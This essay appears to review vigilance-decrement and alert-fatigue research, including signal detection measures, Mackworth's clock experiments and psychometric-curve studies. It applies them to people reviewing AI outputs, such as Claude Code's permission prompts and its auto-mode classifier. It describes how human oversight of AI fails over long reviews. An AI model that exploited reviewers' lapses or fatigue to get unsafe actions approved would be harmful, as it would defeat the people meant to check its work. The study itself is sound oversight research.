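# Vigilance decrement and alert fatigue as evidence about sustained human review of AI outputs

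## Reviewing for rare errors as a detection task

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) have a person check its outputs before they take effect. The reviewer examines items one after another, approving the sound ones and stopping the faulty ones. In some fields the law requires such a check. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). Psychologists have studied the basic form of this task since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s on people watching for rare signals. Two findings from older kinds of monitoring are relevant to reviewing AI outputs. The vigilance decrement is the decline, over time spent on a monitoring task, in the share of signals a person detects. Alert fatigue is the tendency of people to respond less to alerts when they receive many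 that are false, repeated or unimportant.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which a programmer approves or refuses a permission prompt before the agent runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, and users approve 97% of the prompts. The company suspects that many users click through by reflex, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. That may well be right, but the approval rate doesn't show it, because most commands are harmless and a careful programmer would approve nearly all of them too. Evidence of carelessness has to come from the dangerous commands. When one of these appeared in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, most of them approved it.

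The signal is the rare item that the reviewer must catch. Each item either is or isn't a signal, and the reviewer either flags or approves it, so there are four possible results.

| | Reviewer flags the item | Reviewer approves the item |
|---|---|---|
| Item is faulty (a signal) | Hit | Miss |
| Item is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

"Correct rejection" is an awkward term here, since it means the reviewer approved a sound item. It comes from psychology, where the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present.

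The table holds only two independent numbers, as Wixted explains in *Signal Detection Theory* (2026). The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer catches, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer lets through, so they add up to one. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags, and the remaining sound outputs are correct rejections. Describing a reviewer therefore takes both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Accuracy alone is close to useless when faults are rare. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time but catches no faults.

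Real review work adds two difficulties that laboratory tasks avoid. First, a miss goes unnoticed at the time, because the faulty item looks just like the sound ones around it. Second, someone has to decide what counts as a fault. This is easy enough for a wrong figure, but whether a recommendation is unfair depends on which standard of fairness the organisation has chosen, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024).

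### Time on task, rarity and poor alerts

People often put a missed fault down to "fatigue", a word that runs together at least three effects.

In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe the decrement as a decline in the detection of occasional targets over a relatively long watch. To isolate it, an experimenter compares the early part of a watch with the late part while keeping the kind of item and the share of signals constant. A reviewer who misses the same share of errors in the first ten minutes as in the last ten is not showing a vigilance decrement.

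Rarity can cause misses even when reviewers have not been working for long. Prevalence is the share of items that are signals, and the low-prevalence effect is the rise in the miss rate when signals become rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled experiments in which people searched images for a target that was present in about half of trials in one condition and in 30% or fewer in the other. They report that the main change throughout this literature is that people become less willing to say a target is there, so misses rise and false alarms typically fall. Prevalence in cancer screening and airport baggage checks is well below 1%, much lower than in laboratory experiments.

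Alert fatigue depends on a person's history with a source of warnings. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, the vast majority of alerts that clinicians see when ordering drugs by computer have no clinical consequence, so clinicians should ignore them, but they then ignore the critical ones as well. The concept is popular but poorly measured. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found an operational definition in only one of 22 systematic reviews, and that definition used the number of alerts as a proxy. Many other researchers rely on the override rate, although a clinician may be right to override an alert.

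Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians to test two possible mechanisms. These were overload, in which too much uninformative material crowds out the rest, and desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the longer it has been in use. The likelihood of accepting a clinical reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and it also fell as the share of repeats grew. For six newly introduced reminders, acceptance did not decline over the following months. The data are observational and cover months of use rather than the minutes of a vigilance task, but they give some reason to treat the number and quality of alerts separately from elapsed time.

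A programmer who approves a destructive command at five in the afternoon may be showing all three effects at once. A break might reduce the effect of working for hours, but it won't make dangerous commands more common or the approval prompts less pointless.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A hit rate can fall for more than one reason, and researchers usually use signal detection theory to distinguish among them. Wixted traces the theory to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation is a noisy measurement. On that view, a wrong answer is often an accurate report of a noisy impression, and the pattern of errors gives information about how well a person can tell two things apart.

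Suppose a reviewer reads AI-written summaries, and each one seems wrong to some degree. Faulty summaries seem more wrong on average, but some sound ones read oddly and some faulty ones read smoothly. Signal detection theory represents each kind as a normal distribution along a single scale of evidence. The reviewer flags any summary whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the means of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The criterion, or c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those means. A higher c means that the reviewer needs more evidence before flagging a summary, which produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

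Both quantities follow from the two rates. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Put the mean of the sound items at 0 and the threshold at t. The false-alarm rate is the part of the sound curve above t, which makes t equal to −z(false-alarm rate). The hit rate is the part of the faulty curve above t, and since that curve has its mean at d′, z(hit rate) equals d′ − t. Substituting for t gives

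d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The midpoint lies at d′/2, so the criterion is t − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645, d′ is about 2.49 and c is about 0.40. The table compares this starting point with three changes that could each lower the hit rate later in the day.

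| Reviewer | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.49 | 0.40 | 80% | 5% |
| With a stricter criterion | 2.49 | 0.90 | about 63% | about 1.6% |
| With lower sensitivity | 2.00 | 0.40 | about 73% | about 8% |
| Inattentive to a fifth of the items, approving them by default | 2.11 (apparent) | 0.70 (apparent) | 64% | 4% |

Hits fall when either the criterion rises or sensitivity drops, but false alarms fall in the first case and rise in the second. This is the main argument Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make in *Beyond detection rate* against vigilance studies that report only the hit rate.

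The last row, which describes lapses, is more troublesome. During a lapse, the reviewer's attention is elsewhere, so the response does not depend on the item. Lapses remove hits and false alarms in equal proportion. The formulas then give a lower d′ and a higher c, even though the reviewer judged every attended item exactly as before. Klein and Feltmate raise this possibility for long watches, where someone who has looked away or begun to daydream would be hard to distinguish from someone who has become both less sensitive and more cautious.

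The right remedy depends on why the hit rate fell. If only the criterion has moved, the reviewer can recover the lost hits by flagging as readily as before, and false alarms return to 5%. If d′ has fallen to 2.0, the reviewer can return to 80% hits only by accepting a false-alarm rate of about 12%. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, and the remedies based on that diagnosis would have failed if the cause had been a loss of sensitivity.

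Researchers have begun to apply the same split to checking AI work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, each with or without an account of the checks supposedly behind it. The models caught more than 99% of the planted errors however long the account was. But in the most susceptible model, wrong rejections of sound recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed. The models always had the contrary evidence in view, and people may not shift in the same direction. Studies of people who take AI advice still face the same measurement problem. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that they mostly record performance and agreement with the AI, which cannot be used to tell whether a design has moved the evidence threshold.

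The calculation assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, which yes/no decisions cannot test. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal widths particularly suspect for some tasks. If the assumption is wrong, a change in criterion alone can show up as a change in d′. The method also needs a fair number of false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that observers in classic vigilance tasks make so few that the rate can hardly fall, which makes a stricter criterion indistinguishable from lower sensitivity. Reviewers of AI outputs may also see too few signals to calculate a hit rate. At one fault per 1,000 items, a day of 500 decisions will more often than not contain no faults.

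### Screening a stream and answering alerts

Some reviewers look at every item as it arrives. Others respond to alerts, so they see only the items a machine has already picked out. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, named this second role the alerted-monitor role and found it on flight decks and in power plant control rooms.

Permission prompts share features of both these kinds of work. Like alerts, they interrupt the user and require an answer, but they appear for whole classes of action, harmless or not, so the user is in effect screening a raw stream. In Anthropic's auto mode, the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans since August 2026, a classifier sorts each action as safe or risky and blocks the risky ones. After a block, the agent usually finds another approach or asks the user for approval. Manual prompts return only after three blocks in a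 row or twenty in a session.

What an alerted reviewer sees depends on the positive predictive value (PPV) of the detector, which is the share of its alerts that are real. For a detector with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, working at prevalence p,

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

Suppose 10 of 10,000 AI outputs are faulty, a prevalence of 0.1%. A detector that catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs raises 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones. Its PPV is about 8%, meaning that about one alert in twelve is real. The detector is good, with a d′ of about 3.6 compared with 2.49 for the reviewer in the earlier example, but most of its alerts are false because nearly all the outputs are sound. If 1% of the outputs were faulty, the same detector would raise 90 real alerts and 99 false ones.

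The reviewer now reads about 109 outputs instead of 10,000, but never sees the tenth faulty output because the detector misses it. Prevalence among the flagged outputs equals the detector's PPV, so it rises from 0.1% to 8%, which ought to weaken the low-prevalence effect. However, the reviewer spends the day on alerts that are mostly false, and alert fatigue develops under these conditions.

Designers can reduce the number of alerts in the queue by raising the detector's threshold. With d′ unchanged, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 7 real alerts and 10 false ones, but the detector would miss 3 faults in 10. In safety work, designers usually lower the threshold instead. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a fail-safe approach in which they set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. The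 many resulting false alarms can erode operators' trust, and operators respond more slowly and less often, which is known as the cry-wolf phenomenon. Sorkin and Woods therefore modelled the machine and the person as one system. The threshold that optimised the detector's own hits and false alarms did not give the best result for the pair, because that result depended heavily on how the person monitored.

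*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) concludes that the best policy for reviewers who see every item along with the detector's verdict is to use two criteria, a lower one for flagged items and a higher one for the rest. This is sensible on average, but a fault the detector has missed must then look worse than usual before the reviewer will stop it.

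## How detection falls during a long watch

The vigilance decrement has the longest experimental record of the effects that can make a reviewer miss errors. Psychologists first studied it as a military problem. During the Second World War, British aircrews patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. The observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. Norman Mackworth was commissioned to study the problem and set out to learn how long an operator's shift should last. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) dates the commission to 1943.

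### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's apparatus was a blank clock face. According to See's *Vigilance* (2014), a black pointer moved 0.3 inches along the edge once a second, and occasionally moved 0.6 inches instead. This double jump was the signal. Subjects sat alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw it.

Accounts differ on how often the double jumps occurred. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) reports 12 in 20 minutes. *A vigilance-like decrement without vigilance* (Riddick), which borrowed the schedule for a later experiment, describes a fixed gap of 45 seconds followed by a variable wait that averaged 105 seconds, which gives 12 signals per half-hour. Both descriptions would be right if each half-hour had its 12 signals within 20 minutes and then a long gap, and *Perception and Communication* (Broadbent, 1958) mentions that some intervals were much longer than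 others. The pointer made 1,800 moves in half an hour, so 12 signals give a prevalence of about 0.7%. Several recent experiments use 10% or 20%, so the original clock is a better match for work in which errors are rare.

Subjects did considerably better in the first half-hour than in any later one. The National Academies chapter puts the loss at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a more gradual decline over the rest of the session. Mackworth found a similar pattern with a simulated radar screen and with a listening task in which the signal was a longer tone than usual. After hearing of these results, the Royal Air Force sorted its records of submarine detections by how long the operator had been on watch and found a similar rapid drop. These records matter because aircrews hunting submarines had a great deal at stake, whereas laboratory volunteers have little and may simply stop trying.

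Mackworth then varied the conditions. When two people took alternate half-hours, detection stayed roughly constant, so a half-hour break was enough for a full recovery. In another version, the subject worked for the whole two hours but got a telephone call halfway through asking for an even better effort. Detection returned to its starting level, but the gain was gone after another half-hour. Shalev adds that waiting for the call made performance worse overall. Detection held up for the full two hours when a loudspeaker gave feedback after every signal, either "Yes, that's right" or "You missed one there". It also held up when subjects took benzedrine, an amphetamine, but dummy tablets had no effect.

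Some subjects had a second display that showed an aircraft crossing a map, and Mackworth warned them to be on high alert and expect more signals once it entered a danger zone. Their detection declined as much as everyone else's. This seems at odds with the effect of the telephone call, which also urged subjects to try harder. One difference is that the call interrupted the watch, whereas subjects heard about the danger zone beforehand. Klein and Feltmate class both the call and the half-hour break as salient interruptions. Broadbent also reports that another psychologist, Fraser, accidentally found no decline on the clock test when he sat in the room. Fraser then tested this directly on a different task and found that the experimenter's presence sharply improved performance.

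The decline also depended on the display. Mackworth's subjects declined sharply when the radar echo was dim and very little when it was bright. Fraser showed people a series of circles and asked them to report the occasional one of unusual size. Detection fell over the session if each circle was visible for one second, but not if it stayed for more than two. Adams ran a similar experiment and found no significant effect of duration on the decline, so Fraser's result is not secure. Broadbent got a compatible result when people watched twenty dials on which a dangerous reading remained until they responded. They were no slower at the end of the session than at the beginning.

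An AI output normally stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, which makes review look more like the dials than the clock. But the reviewer's chance to notice a fault still ends when they approve the output, and a reviewer who is moving quickly may make that chance as short as Fraser's one second.

In a variant of the clock test, Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews had subjects press one key for double jumps and another for every ordinary jump. Their detection declined even though they were continually active. This suggests that making a reviewer click "approve" on each item does little by itself to maintain attention.

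Later researchers tried to establish how fast the decline develops. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies on common graphs. For stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals like the clock's produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes as well as failing attention. In a later analysis by Teichner, cited by See, at least half of the final loss occurred within the first 15 minutes. In especially demanding tasks, the decline can begin within five minutes.

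Teichner harshly criticised the data because most researchers reported detection in blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the curve, and few had measured how well the same people could detect the signal before the watch began. Similarly, an organisation that compared its reviewers' second hour with their fourth might well find no decline, because most of it would already have happened.

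### What falls: willingness to report, or ability to tell

A hit rate alone can't show whether Mackworth's subjects became worse at seeing double jumps or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory reached vigilance research at a 1961 symposium, where, according to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent explained it to the other participants. Colquhoun and the Royal Navy had both seen false alarms change in step with hits during a watch. Broadbent suspected that sensitivity (d′) stayed the same and that people came to want more evidence before reporting a signal.

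Two papers in 1963 reached opposite conclusions about whether sensitivity (d′) falls during a watch. Broadbent and Gregory had observers rate their confidence and concluded that the criterion for reporting a signal had risen while d′ had not changed. However, hits did not fall over time in that study, so there was no decrement to explain. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that swept smoothly and occasionally paused. They found that d′ fell as the watch went on, even in a forced-choice version, in which a person's willingness to say "yes" makes no difference.

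In 1965 Broadbent and Gregory ran another test, using a flash every 3.5 seconds, with some flashes slightly brighter than the rest. Again, d′ did not fall. They suggested that sensitivity falls only in tasks with difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this highly unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had seen sensitivity fall at every level of difficulty, from a d′ of 3.0 down to 1.0, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. Sensitivity held steady over time, but the criterion rose, and it rose more when signals were rarer.

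Event rate, the number of items per minute, offered a way to resolve the conflict. Jane Mackworth later ran an experiment in which d′ for brighter flashes fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. Raja Parasuraman's 1979 paper combined event rate with a second factor, whether the observer can judge each item from the item alone (a simultaneous task) or has to compare it with a remembered standard (a successive task).

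Parasuraman tested the combination with sounds. In the simultaneous task, each event was a short burst of noise, and the signal was a tone embedded in the burst. In the successive task, each event was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder tone, so listeners had to remember how loud the usual one was. Events came either 15 or 30 times a minute, with about one signal a minute at the slow rate and two at the fast rate to keep prevalence equal. Listeners rated their confidence after every event through three 15-minute blocks. Hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, but sensitivity declined only in the fast successive one. A second experiment with lights gave the same contrast between successive and simultaneous tasks.

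Reviewing AI outputs can resemble a simultaneous task, such as checking a summary against a source document on the same screen, or a successive one, such as judging an answer against a policy remembered from training. But Parasuraman counted a task as fast only if events came at least 24 times a minute, and few people can read text at that pace. On this account, most reviewers should grow more reluctant to flag outputs as the hours pass, but not worse at telling good ones from bad.

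See and colleagues challenged this picture in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they subtracted sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first, so a positive value means that sensitivity fell. They divided this difference by the square root of the mean square error for the time effect, which reflects how much scores vary for reasons other than time. The average was 0.71, and the great majority of conditions showed a loss. They also split tasks by whether the signal was a physical change, such as a dimmer light, or something symbolic, such as a particular digit.

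| Task | Event rate | Material | Conditions | Mean effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Low | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous | Low | Symbolic | 1 | 0.00 |
| Simultaneous | High | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | High | Symbolic | 30 | 0.47 |
| Successive | Low | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Successive | Low | Symbolic | 3 | 0.78 |
| Successive | High | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
| Successive | High | Symbolic | 5 | 0.76 |

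The largest mean loss is in slow, simultaneous, sensory tasks, where Parasuraman would have expected none. The symbolic rows are the closest to reading, but three of the four rest on five conditions or fewer. The fourth, for fast simultaneous tasks, rests on 30. The simple average loss over conditions is about 0.5 for symbolic material and 0.7 for sensory material. In the team's regression, the predicted loss for simultaneous judgements of symbols was close to zero at the slowest event rates and rose to about 0.5 at the fastest. For successive judgements of symbols, the predicted loss fell modestly as events came faster.

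These effect sizes are also hard to convert into missed signals because they express the loss relative to the scatter in the data, so an effect of 0.71 could correspond to a large or a small drop in d′. An earlier review by Swets of about 30 applications of signal detection theory to vigilance, half of them in industry, gives some idea of the scale. In the studies where the loss of d′ was statistically significant, it was around 20%. In almost every study, hits fell at least partly because observers adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal.

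A more serious objection is that some of the measured losses may be artefacts. Thomson and colleagues argue that modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that observers make almost no false alarms. A rising criterion is then mistaken for a loss of sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht raised the same problem about the classic tasks.

An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a reviewer's true d′ is 3.5 throughout and each block contains 100 sound items. At first the threshold lies 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of the sound items, which gives 84% hits and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. Later it rises to 3.0, which gives 69% hits and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With only 100 sound items, the reviewer may well make no false alarms in either block. d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero, so suppose the researcher substitutes half a false alarm, or 0.5%, in each block.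 The calculated d′ then drops from about 3.6 to 3.1, although only the threshold changed.

Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. One group saw only everyday objects as non-targets. For the other group, the experimenters replaced some objects with lures, creatures without four legs, and made lures as common as targets. Sensitivity fell in both groups when calculated from all the responses, but not when calculated from only the targets and lures, where people made enough false alarms to measure. The criterion still rose in that second calculation.

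That is good evidence that the artefact occurs, but it does not show that every reported loss is an artefact. Fraulini and colleagues argue in a rebuttal that the critique leaves out large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. For example, observers in Jane Mackworth and Taylor's clock task made plenty of false alarms in most conditions, and d′ still fell.

### Separating the causes with a psychometric curve

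Lapses add to the difficulty because, under the usual formulas, they falsely appear as changes in both d′ and the criterion. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley note in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that four things might be changing, and two measurements, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, are too few to identify them all.

McCarley and Yamani's way round this was to vary the strength of the stimulus from trial to trial. If the signal is a gap between two dots that is wider than some standard, the experimenter shows many different gaps, some far below the standard, some close to it and some far above. For each gap width, the experimenter records how often the person says "yes". Plotting that share against width gives an S-shaped psychometric curve, whose equation is

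P(yes|x) = λγ + (1−λ)Φ((x−c)/σ).

Here P(yes|x) is the probability that the person reports a signal when the stimulus has strength x. The lapse rate, λ, is the share of trials on which the person is not attending. The guess rate, γ, is the probability of saying "yes" during a lapse. The cutoff, c, is the perceived strength above which an attentive person says "yes". It corresponds to the criterion, but is measured on the scale of the stimulus instead of as a distance from the midpoint between two distributions. The noise, σ, is the standard deviation of the random error in the person's impression, and more noise means lower sensitivity. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z.

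The equation adds two cases. With probability λ the person has lapsed and says "yes" with probability γ whatever the stimulus was, which contributes λγ. With probability 1−λ the person is paying attention and receives an impression equal to x plus normal noise. The impression exceeds the cutoff with probability Φ((x−c)/σ).

Raising c shifts the curve to the right, and raising σ makes it less steep. Lapses lower the ceiling to 1 − λ(1−γ), because a person who isn't attending can miss even an obvious signal. The floor is λγ. The next table gives invented figures for three stimuli: a harmless item (strength 0), a weak signal (strength 2) and a strong signal (strength 4). The starting values are c = 1.5, σ = 1, λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.2.

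| Change | "Yes" to a harmless item | "Yes" to a weak signal | "Yes" to a strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 67% | 95% |
| Cutoff rises to 2.5 | 2% | 30% | 90% |
| Noise rises to 1.5 | 16% | 61% | 91% |
| Lapse rate rises to 0.2 | 9% | 59% | 84% |
| Lapse rate rises to 0.2, guess rate falls to 0 | 5% | 55% | 80% |

Observers who raise their cutoff for reporting a signal miss mostly weak signals, but when their attention lapses they miss strong ones too. In review work, a higher cutoff mostly lets borderline faults through, while a lapse can also lead a reviewer to approve an output that anybody would have stopped on a second look.

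A researcher using this method fits one curve to the first block of the watch and another to the last, then compares the four estimates. One person may not give enough responses for a reliable curve, so McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates everyone's curves together and uses the group's data to make each person's estimate more stable. They tested 99 young adults on a visual task and found evidence for a higher cutoff, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses. The loss of sensitivity was notable because this method is much less prone to the floor effect that Thomson and colleagues had described.

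It has not held up well since. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022) fitted the same kind of curves to existing data from 553 people, whose task included occasional trials on which the central arrow in a display was slightly out of line. They found robust changes in the criterion and the lapse rate but none in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate note that a conventional analysis of the same data had shown a highly significant fall in sensitivity, where the curve analysis found lapses instead. Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that McCarley and Yamani's subjects had to keep a standard in memory, and that this memory may have become less exact while their eyesight stayed equally good. This would fit Parasuraman's successive tasks.

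The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports an experiment designed to make sensitivity fall, if it ever does. Its 356 participants judged the distance between pairs of small probes, embedded in moving visual noise, at a forced pace of 40 trials a minute. Lapses became more common, the cutoff for saying "yes" rose, and people guessed "yes" less often when they lapsed. The model comparison gave decisive evidence against a fall in sensitivity. The preprint also reanalyses data from an earlier study that had seemed to show such a fall, and attributes that result to a misspecified model.

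Two conference abstracts with simpler methods report different results for sensitivity (d′). In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images that normally lasted 800 milliseconds and responded whenever one lasted 1,200. Both d′ and the hit rate fell over time, and the criterion rose. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, used a similar but slower stream and required a "short" or "long" judgement on every trial. The criterion also rose, but d′ showed no reliable change.

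Requiring an answer every time may explain the difference. When people respond only to targets, the experimenter can't tell a deliberate "no" from a moment of inattention, and lapses lower the calculated d′. Requiring a response to every item makes omissions visible. Skinner and colleagues found that omissions increased, but these did not drive the change in criterion. The two experiments also differed in pace, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

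Overall, the evidence favours a rising criterion and more lapses as the usual causes of the decrement in sensory tasks. Gyles and colleagues, who also applied this kind of model to a numerical monitoring task, think the criterion explains most of the change in raw detection rates in the earlier curve studies. They add that a loss of sensitivity, when it occurs, may reduce detection only slightly. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates and lapses can each create a spurious loss of sensitivity, but they think it unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss entirely, and they want researchers to revisit the old taxonomy with methods that avoid these artefacts. Their caution seems right to me for tasks that depend on memory, where the results still conflict.

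### Depletion and reallocation

People find vigilance tasks both tedious and hard, and they give them high scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental workload. Grier and colleagues (2003) cite these scores as evidence against a view psychologists long held, that detection falls because monitoring gives people so little to do that their arousal drops.

Resource depletion theory starts from this finding. It holds that monitoring draws on a limited supply of mental energy, which runs down during the watch and leaves the observer less able to process each item. The theory predicts that sensitivity will fall, that it will fall faster when items come quickly or the judgement is demanding, and that rest will restore it. Parasuraman's results with the fast successive task fit these predictions well. So do experiments in the National Academies chapter, where observers performed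 worse when events came at irregular times and left no predictable gaps for rest.

The rival theories hold that capacity stays the same but attention goes elsewhere. In Thomson, Besner and Smilek's resource control theory, attention drifts to unrelated thoughts, either because the person's control over it slips or because they choose to think about something else. This predicts more lapses as time passes, and a quick recovery when the observer has a reason to attend. As Gyles and colleagues point out, a partial drift would also lower sensitivity, so a measured loss of sensitivity doesn't show which theory is right.

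Recovery without rest is more informative. Mackworth's subjects returned to full efficiency when the telephone rang, although they had been working for an hour and did not stop. Depletion could still explain this if the call made them draw on a reserve, and the gain did disappear within half an hour. The effect of feedback is harder to explain this way, because it kept detection up for two hours. The preprint with 356 participants is also hard to reconcile with depletion, because sensitivity did not fall even though the task's pace and visual noise should have drained any such resource. High workload scores are compatible with either theory, since keeping one's mind on a dull task takes effort whether or not a resource runs out.

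Holland's older theory treats looking as an action rewarded by each detection, so people look less when rewards are rare. Riddick tested this with two pigeons that pecked a key for grain on Mackworth's schedule, with each reward available for only one second. The share of rewards the birds collected fell over the two-hour session, much as human detection does. One bird pecked less often as time went on, and the other timed its pecks less well. The sample was small, and the birds may have become less hungry, but the result shows that Mackworth's schedule can produce a decline in an animal that has no instructions to be vigilant.

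Neither depletion nor reallocation explains by itself why the criterion rises, which is the most consistent finding. Craig proposed probability matching as the explanation, in which observers first overestimate how common signals are, then report fewer until their reports are about as frequent as the signals. Klein and Feltmate consider Craig's analysis of 30 published studies strong support for the idea. The overestimate is understandable because experimenters usually give a short practice session in which signals are much more frequent than in the test.

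If this is right, part of the laboratory decrement comes from newcomers adjusting to the task. Someone who has reviewed AI outputs for months has presumably adjusted already, so they might show little decline within a shift but still miss many faults from the start.

Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain all the results, and expect several causes to act together. These causes call for different remedies. A reviewer who has used up a limited resource needs time off or a slower stream. One whose attention has drifted may recover after an interruption or with feedback, which Caruso and colleagues have since studied in searches for rare targets. A reviewer who has learned to expect sound outputs would still expect them after a break.

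## Whether detection falls in reading and professional judgement

Most experiments on the vigilance decrement used lights, tones or pointers that appeared briefly, at a pace the experimenter chose. Someone who reviews a contract summary or a block of code has to judge what it means, decides how long to spend on it and can go back to it. Any of these differences might weaken the decline in detection. Laboratory studies with digits and letters change the material but usually keep the forced pace. Hospital records cover experts who work at their own speed, on cases where a miss can be fatal.

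### Watching numbers for an attack

Gyles and colleagues designed a monitoring task in which eyesight would not limit performance. Online volunteers imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds they saw a new column of four three-digit numbers, each representing the activity on one server. They pressed the space bar if the four numbers together suggested an attack. Ordinary readings came from a normal distribution with a mean of 490, and attack readings from one with a mean of 510. Both distributions had a standard deviation of 20, so they overlapped heavily. Attacks made up 20% of the columns.

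A volunteer who judged each column by one number could reach a d′ of at most 1, because the means are 20 apart and the standard deviation is also 20. Averaging four independent numbers reduces the standard deviation to 10 and raises the highest possible d′ to 2. The volunteers therefore had to estimate an average in their heads 40 times a minute for 12 minutes. This required them to judge what symbols mean, though each judgement was much quicker than reading a paragraph.

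The team compared the first and last four minutes using a model in which a person is either attentive or inattentive on each trial. An attentive person estimates the average of the four numbers and compares the estimate with a cutoff, while an inattentive person guesses. The model's equation has the same form as McCarley and Yamani's psychometric curve, with the true average as the strength of the stimulus and the standard deviation of the error in the estimate as the internal noise.

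Lapses rose from 5% of trials to 7%, and during lapses people guessed "yes" 56% of the time, down from 70%. Internal noise fell from 8.7 to 8.0, so when people were paying attention, they estimated the averages slightly better by the end. The cutoff hardly moved. Overall, hits fell by about one percentage point and false alarms by slightly less, and neither change was clearly different from zero.

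Two extra lapses in every 100 trials can lower the hit rate by at most about two percentage points. Gyles and colleagues estimated that the changes in lapses and guessing would have lowered it by 1.4 points on their own, while the better estimates would have raised it by 1.0. They suggest that the estimates improved because people learned to average more accurately, or because some had begun by looking at only part of each column. Resource depletion theory predicts that the estimates would get worse.

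These figures warrant caution. The guess rate implies that participants pressed a key on more than half of the trials they were not attending to, which is strangely high. Some of the "lapses" may be slips or hasty presses. The team also excluded 20 of its 200 volunteers because their d′ was below 0.25 in at least one block. This rule removes people who misunderstood the task, but it would also remove anyone whose performance collapsed near the end.

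The stable cutoff is the clearest difference from sensory tasks, in which people nearly always become more reluctant to report a signal. The volunteers knew from the instructions that ordinary activity averages below 500 and attacks average above it, so they didn't have to learn the cutoff from experience. A number is also easier to remember exactly than the brightness of a light. Reviewers have these advantages when they check invoices against a spending limit, but not when they decide whether a chatbot's tone is acceptable.

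### Why studies of symbols disagree

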